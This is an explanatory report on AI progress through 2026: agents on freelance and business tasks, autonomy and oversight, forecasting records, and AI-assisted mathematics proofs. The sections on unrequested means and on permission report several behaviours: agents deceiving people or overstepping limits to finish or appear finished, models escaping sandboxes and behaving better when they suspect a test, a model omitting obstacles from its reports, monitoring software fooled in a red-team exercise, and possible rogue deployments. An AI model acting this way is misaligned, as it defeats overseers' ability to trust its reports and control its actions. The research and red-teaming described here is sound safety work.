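Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents' working conditions also improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent in the July results had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful chip if it needed one. A separate critic agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until the work passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had $150 per project and the other July models had $50, but their conditions were otherwise roughly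 the same, so most of the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 probably comes from the models.

With a budget of $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 could cost up to about $950 per acceptable project, compared with an average price of $633 for the professionals. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum would be about $360. Someone also has to identify the acceptable work. The judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare each one with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have.

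### What the failures look like

In 2025 many agents failed in crude ways. Nearly 18% of their submissions contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others showed a house that looked different in each view. The most common problem, in 46% of submissions, was poor quality.

By July 2026 the failures had become harder to see. One client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and Fable 5 produced a ring that looked good until a judge examined the prongs holding the stone and found them crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made by an image generator, but the actual three-dimensional model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work, none of which a client would have accepted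 as finished.

Agents are poor at catching such faults themselves. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents that couldn't check and fix their work, especially in architecture and game design, where checking means looking at the result or playing with it. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were still too optimistic about their own output, which is why adding the critic helped. Agents in the experiment with open-ended research papers also had a critic, but they responded to its criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again. A critic is probably more useful when the remedy is to redo a ring than when it is to abandon an idea after a week of work.

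An AI judge also shares many of the weaknesses of the agents it is judging. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.3%. To catch the false bathroom picture, a judge has to inspect the bathroom model in the design program, and agents are still weak at operating such programs. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether one is good enough to hire.

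The projects also show that a time horizon can predict little outside software. Models' success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything they rose slightly. Without that decline, the curve that METR fits to its results to estimate a time horizon has no meaningful 50% point. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly.

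The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to a client, working in a team or waiting months for results, so an agent that completed all 240 of its projects might still be a poor employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

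### Running a small business

Running a business is a good test for an agent because an owner can state the goal in a sentence, but the work consists of many small decisions that affect one another for months. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in early 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. These tasks are simple, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some, for example by misreading a delivery schedule and acting on the mistake for the rest of the run. The models rarely recovered once something had gone wrong. The failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

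In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, went much better, though customers could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals.

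Those models are long out of date. In November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a more open-ended version of the problem, which he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues.

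Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced this plan. Fable put its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial before Fable could take anyone's money, partly because he doubted that customers would get something of quality in return. The trial is good evidence that an agent can now choose a sensible course from a very vague goal, but it ended too early to show whether Fable would have avoided the slow collapses that ended many runs of Vending-Bench.

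Mollick's other projects suggest that agents are still worse at noticing errors than at fixing them, particularly errors of taste. He asked Fable to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into something enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable noticed none of the problems by itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. When he had it write a research paper with other agents as critics, it added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything, so the paper reached 182 pages. He had also told it to register its plan publicly before looking at the results, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

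### How long agents run and when people step in

Agents can now work for days without help if a machine can check their progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and an installer. The engineer left many design decisions to the agent, but the subagents could find most of their mistakes by testing the programs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same pattern across several AI companies. Agents rebuilt complex programs that would take a person weeks, but they did significantly worse at problems that called for strategic judgement or working out what an opponent would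 do.

In ordinary use, agents work for much shorter periods than in the eight-day run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, examined how people use Claude Code. The agent typically worked for less than a minute before returning control to the user. In the longest one in a thousand stretches of work, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

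The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic took this as a sign that models could already work more independently than users allowed. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for problems.

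How often people step in is an ambiguous measure of autonomy. A rising number of interruptions could mean that agents are getting worse, that people are giving them harder work, or that people have replaced many small approvals with a few corrections. At OpenAI, people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A single correction on a task that long may have saved hours of work.

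### Means that nobody asked for

An agent with an open-ended goal has to find its own means, and some of them may be means that the person would have forbidden. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains how this could happen without anyone wanting it. (Dan Hendrycks later helped to create the Remote Labor Index.)

Hendrycks imagines a company that has used AI without trouble for a year to write advertisements from detailed instructions. The company then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole marketing campaign. A campaign takes money and staff, so the company gives the AI a bank account, control over other AI systems, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Most companies add a rule such as "don't break the law", but a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule can do everything the stricter agent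 can and a few things more, so it will generally do better, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks expects that, over many generations, the agents that spread most widely will be those that deceive people and gather power, because both help with almost any goal.

This step in Hendrycks's argument leaves out how other people respond to an agent with more options. Without that response, extra options can't hurt an agent that uses them only when they help. But a customer may refuse to hire an agent that could land them in court, and hire a stricter one instead. The argument is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the customer, or where nobody finds out.

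The evidence so far that agents use means nobody requested is stronger than the evidence that they seek power. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. However, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Many of the incidents of deception or overstepping came from tests with a definite end, which suggests that agents can behave this way without an open-ended goal, when a narrow one is too hard to reach honestly.

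METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face.

Recent Anthropic models are some evidence against Hendrycks's view that competition favours looser limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 situations, most of which an agent could solve only by leaving its permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Each model was more capable than the last, so an agent can become better at reaching goals and also more willing to fail when success would break a rule. But Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the improvement could therefore occur only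 when the model suspects a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have moved the other way. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He finds that it is good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly, and that it commonly does more than the user intended. This is one commentator's judgement, but it fits OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If developers train agents on open-ended work using AI judges as generous as the Center for AI Safety's, they would reward false work like the bathroom picture.

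### A property or a permission

A model's autonomy depends on what people allow it to do as well as on its capability, though people often speak of it as a property of the model alone. A long time horizon is therefore not enough to show that a model is autonomous. Fable could read council agendas for Mollick because he let it use the web, and it stopped to ask before sending requests to local governments. When he told it to produce a demonstration instead of a business, it did.

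An agent works alone only as far as both its ability and its users' permission allow. Ability was the limit for the freelance projects in July, since the agents had time, software and money but still failed at most of them. In everyday programming, permission was probably the limit for many users at the start of 2026, because the longest runs kept growing even when the models didn't change. Autonomy can therefore rise quickly in a field without any new model, as people stop checking after a few months without trouble. Hendrycks predicted that companies would similarly drop oversight in the name of efficiency after a long period without corrections.

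People can withdraw an agent's permissions, but they may lose a lot by doing so. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's people to keep their coding agents for three months, and a company that restricted its agents would lose some of that help while its competitors kept theirs. This claim is weaker than Hendrycks's because it assumes only that managers don't want to fall behind, not that agents are deceptive.

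METR concluded that in early 2026, agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or consent. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

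A company can notice misbehavior more easily if it can read its agents' reasoning. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the attacks almost immediately if they'd had access to those notes. The most advanced models of the time had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so an agent planning the same attacks would have left such notes where the monitors could read them.

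## How well AI progress has been predicted

Deciding how much freedom to give next year's agents requires some idea of what they will be able to do. Developers can often predict a new model's average error before training it, but they have much more trouble predicting which skills it will have or when a particular skill will appear.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates the loss, L, to training compute, C:

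L = a × C^(−b) + c

Developers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to small models. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above c.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from 2023, shows both what such a law can do and where it stops. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report also describes a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds at the time, whatever the result. Earlier models had got worse at this test as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending the earlier scores would have got even the direction wrong, although the loss came out as predicted. (OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, so some skills are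 easier to predict than others.)

A model can gain a skill while its loss barely changes, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.000005. Scaling laws also don't include dates, so to predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster has to predict how fast companies will add compute and improve their algorithms.

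### The debate over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which scores rose sharply.

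In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring could create the apparent jump in ability. Many tests gave credit only for completely correct answers. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

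The effect is easy to reproduce with a ten-step task that fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 60% of the time would more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Somebody who saw only the test results would think the model had learned nothing as its success rate per step rose from 50% to 60%.

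The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A model that completes each step correctly 70% of the time is nearly useless for that, while one that does so 99% of the time is a good assistant, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly between the two. Forecasters can predict the jump by measuring single steps, but only if they know beforehand which task will matter and which steps it contains.

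Wei and colleagues had already considered strict scoring and thought it explained only part of what they saw. Later results partly supported both views. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. Models of different sizes did about equally well if they had the same loss. That same year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%.

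Most of this work concerned models trained only to predict text. Developers then found other ways to improve models, and the older trends became a poorer guide. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

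### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company fully automates its coding and then builds superintelligence, all during 2027. The scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers and dates.

Early verdicts on the AI 2027 scenario differed widely. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put the world only about a month behind the scenario, while admitting that the predictions due by then were the easiest to verify. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, was giving later dates than before. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI critic Marcus took this as confirmation that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis.

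AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) went through the predictions one by one, and the group graded the scenario again in August 2026. The main results were:

| Subject | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
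| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Agents that act as personal assistants, mid-2025 | Available but not widely used | The same |
| Chinese models in mid-2026 | About six months behind | About four months behind on the ECI |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
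| Leading company secure against criminal groups and insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

For each numerical prediction, the group calculated the pace of actual progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The valuation, for example, was predicted for two months after publication but took about six, which by the simplest calculation is a pace of one third. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

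That average depends on how the predictions are weighted and which forecast progress is compared with. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time horizon for coding was slightly ahead of schedule (1.04) compared with a central path from the group's forecasting model, but well behind (0.66) compared with the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

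Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important miss. By the group's own estimate, AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point. The scenario did better on benchmark scores and data centres, which are less directly related to what AI can do in practice. A reply from the AI 2027 side pointed out that the leading companies' revenue, which the group had put at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

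In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress explains only part of the rise, because the group also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. The biggest numerical error was about public attention. The group reported that the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

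Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to this was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's model-based ones, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In nine months, AI's effect on AI research went from being the scenario's weakest prediction to exceeding what it predicted. Some of this reversal reflects real change at Anthropic, and some probably reflects better information, since no outsider had examined a company's internal data in such detail when the scenario was graded in February.

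Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution was 1.7, which would make the extra speed two to five times what he expected. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR's estimate also covers only one company. Anthropic's own figure was closer to METR's: according to thezvi, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5.

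### Forecasts with many participants

A scenario represents the views of a few people, while a survey can show whether a larger group does better. At the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest began asking people to predict how AI would progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most had worked in AI or studied it, usually for five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

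| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
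| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest updated the reference figures several weeks after releasing the survey, so some forecasters seem to have used the old ones.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The biggest benchmark error was for Cybench, partly because many forecasters thought companies would withhold high cybersecurity scores to avoid closer scrutiny.

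Much of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, still well below the actual total, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

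The forecasts were too low for two benchmarks and too high for one. For effects on the wider world, they were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. These results don't support the idea that forecasters overestimate either benchmark progress or wider effects and underestimate the other. *AI 2027* shows a similar mixture, with revenue ahead of its schedule and public attention far behind.

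It may help to separate spending on AI from the other changes needed before AI changes society. Companies can buy a better model within days. Voters, governments and employers usually respond more slowly, and not always in ways a forecaster would think reasonable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become impressive as fast as the optimists about speed predict, but become useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Naam criticises benchmark forecasts but grants that many of the same forecasters' predictions have been stunningly accurate.

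Effects on the world are also harder to turn into forecasting questions. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) examines what would follow if AI progress became three times as fast. METR says it was too unsure where such a change would lead to ask about anything specific, so it asked about a few broad signs of upheaval, such as unprecedented rises or falls in the world's energy use and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID.

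Accurate one-year forecasts don't show whose longer-term view is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts. Someone can predict next year's scores accurately and still be wrong about what those scores mean for automating research.

Longer-range forecasts have often been inaccurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other topics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

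An influential 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, shows how much one wrong input can distort a forecast. In a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap compute would become, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Her figure came mainly from progress on an easy image-recognition task, where developers had already found most of the gains. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the lower rate and 243 times as efficient at the higher one, so a forecaster using the lower rate would underestimate effective compute by a factor of about 65.

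The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions every year. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is hard to interpret because getting about half right is poor for safe predictions but impressive for unlikely ones. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, finds three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade.

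### What experts expect

Experts disagree most about whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does more of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed-door workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was.

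The organisers chose who came, so the workshop is better evidence of which arguments experts find convincing than of how many hold each view. One finding was that new data may not settle the dispute, because each camp has its own assumptions about how AI research works. In November 2026, for example, METR's figures from Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to predict earlier dates, while OpenAI's figures persuaded Naam that such forecasts were badly wrong.

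Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Interviews are good for finding out why people hold their views, but this sample is too small to show how common those views are in the field.

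Several leaders of AI companies have given dates for different milestones. Jack Clark gave the end of 2028 for AI that can build its own successor without help. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported in November 2026. Legg has been unusually consistent. In 2011, he already gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so both forecasts could be right if Minimal AGI arrives in 2027 and a system that meets his definition arrives in 2029.

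A forecast with a probability is hard to prove wrong. If Minimal AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, Legg can fairly say that he gave that outcome a 35% chance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test for a bolder forecast by Anthropic. The forecast would count as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things, including automating nearly all AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. Redwood Research thinks the forecast will probably fail.

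All three leaders have an interest in being believed, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise more money. Marcus complains that even *AI 2027*, which came from outside the companies, works as advertising for them. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to take a job building it, which could explain much of the gap that Field and colleagues found between company and university researchers. But company staff see models and data that outsiders don't, and Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up did better than Greenblatt's forecast.

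AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a sensible reason for putting a little weight on claims by people at AI companies that they could automate coding by 2029. If nobody at these companies believed this, there would be good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is slight evidence for it.

Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them rely on each other. Greenblatt and the forecaster Peter Wildeford helped write CSET's workshop report, and Wildeford also took part in the AI Digest survey, where he came 14th and Cotra came third. Kokotajlo based his estimate of how much AI speeds up coding partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt, and he deferred partly to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast that speed-up was growing.

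### Direction, date and skill

The hardest parts of AI progress to predict have been when advances would come and which particular skills they would bring, while the general direction was easier. All five benchmark scores in the AI Digest survey rose a great deal, as the forecasters expected, and the forecasters usually had a fair idea of how much scores on a known test would change in a year.

The dates of major milestones are far less certain. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its two longest-serving forecasters have moved their median dates a long way in 2026:

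| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's date moved about two years earlier in eight months, after moving later during 2025. In August the group also specified that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The ranges are also wide. In August Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030. For Lifland the same range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Forecasters can't narrow these ranges much while small changes in the assumed growth rate move the result by years.

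Even a good trend can fail within months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviews forecasts made only a month earlier, when the best time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by April.

Forecasts of particular skills can miss by more than that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected the time horizon on large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and he thinks a factor of well over 100 is plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. The same model's horizon could therefore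 differ 40- to 60-fold between two kinds of programming.

Even scoring a forecast about one skill can be difficult. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a prediction, made with 20% confidence, about how well AI would play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game. At the high end of the prediction, AI would win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice, using general-purpose software and no special training. Agents can clearly play the game by themselves, but one of the main attempts used software built for the game, so its results are little evidence of whether a general agent could learn it as a person does.

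## Effects on other fields of science and technology

If one model's abilities can differ 40- to 60-fold between two kinds of programming, its effects on number theory and medicine should differ even more. Faster progress in AI could still speed up technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years.

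### A century in a decade

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how AI could accelerate science and technology by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Human thinking and institutional calendars wouldn't speed up to match, so it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

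MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the amount of research AI could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, with improvements in training contributing a factor of 10 and additional chips to run the finished models a factor of 2.5. They call this 600 times as fast, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Comparing doublings per year is fairer and gives a ratio of about 82. AI's faster growth matters little while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. But if AI did as much research as people and kept growing at that rate, it would do 25 times as much a year later.

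To work out how much research a century of progress requires, they use Jones's equation with values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4:

- Making technology advance ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
- Keeping up that speed for ten years takes a further 29-fold increase, because ideas get harder to find.
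- Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 620.

In one conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI software never enters a feedback loop, but AI research increases about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research. By the equation used in the same analysis, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

With these values, the economy's returns to research are 0.75 / 2.4, or about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1. Research in general therefore couldn't sustain its own acceleration, although AI research might. The forecast depends on chips and better software supplying new researchers faster than the problems get harder.

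The pace of technological progress also depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider logarithmic returns, which are roughly what Naam expects from large teams of agents. A ten-million-fold increase in research then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that on this assumption the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

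The other difficulty is that experiments take time, and more thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research to 10,000-fold. In their formula, though, extra thought can make up for missing laboratory work without limit. That may be roughly true of choosing which material to test next, but it is false of a trial that has to follow patients for three years, however well it is designed.

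They reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. The arithmetic is correct, but a patient might not consider this a century of progress. The average is also hard to interpret because a field that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, now produces less than 1% of American GDP.

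MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in March 2025 that AI would accelerate some fields more than others. They expected the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

### Mathematics

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

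OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods, so no fast algorithm can do it unless a very large class of other hard problems also has fast solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

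On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he began serious work on it with Claude on 6 October and had the proof by 16 November. Alpöge chose the direction, but he said Claude's mathematical ability far exceeded his own by the end.

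The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to get through it. Volunteers certified it in one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts have examined it carefully.
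2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step of the proof is valid, according to several checking programs written in different languages.

One of those programs needed about 28 minutes and another just over three. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard was very excited by the proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge himself says it uses some methods outside his expertise.

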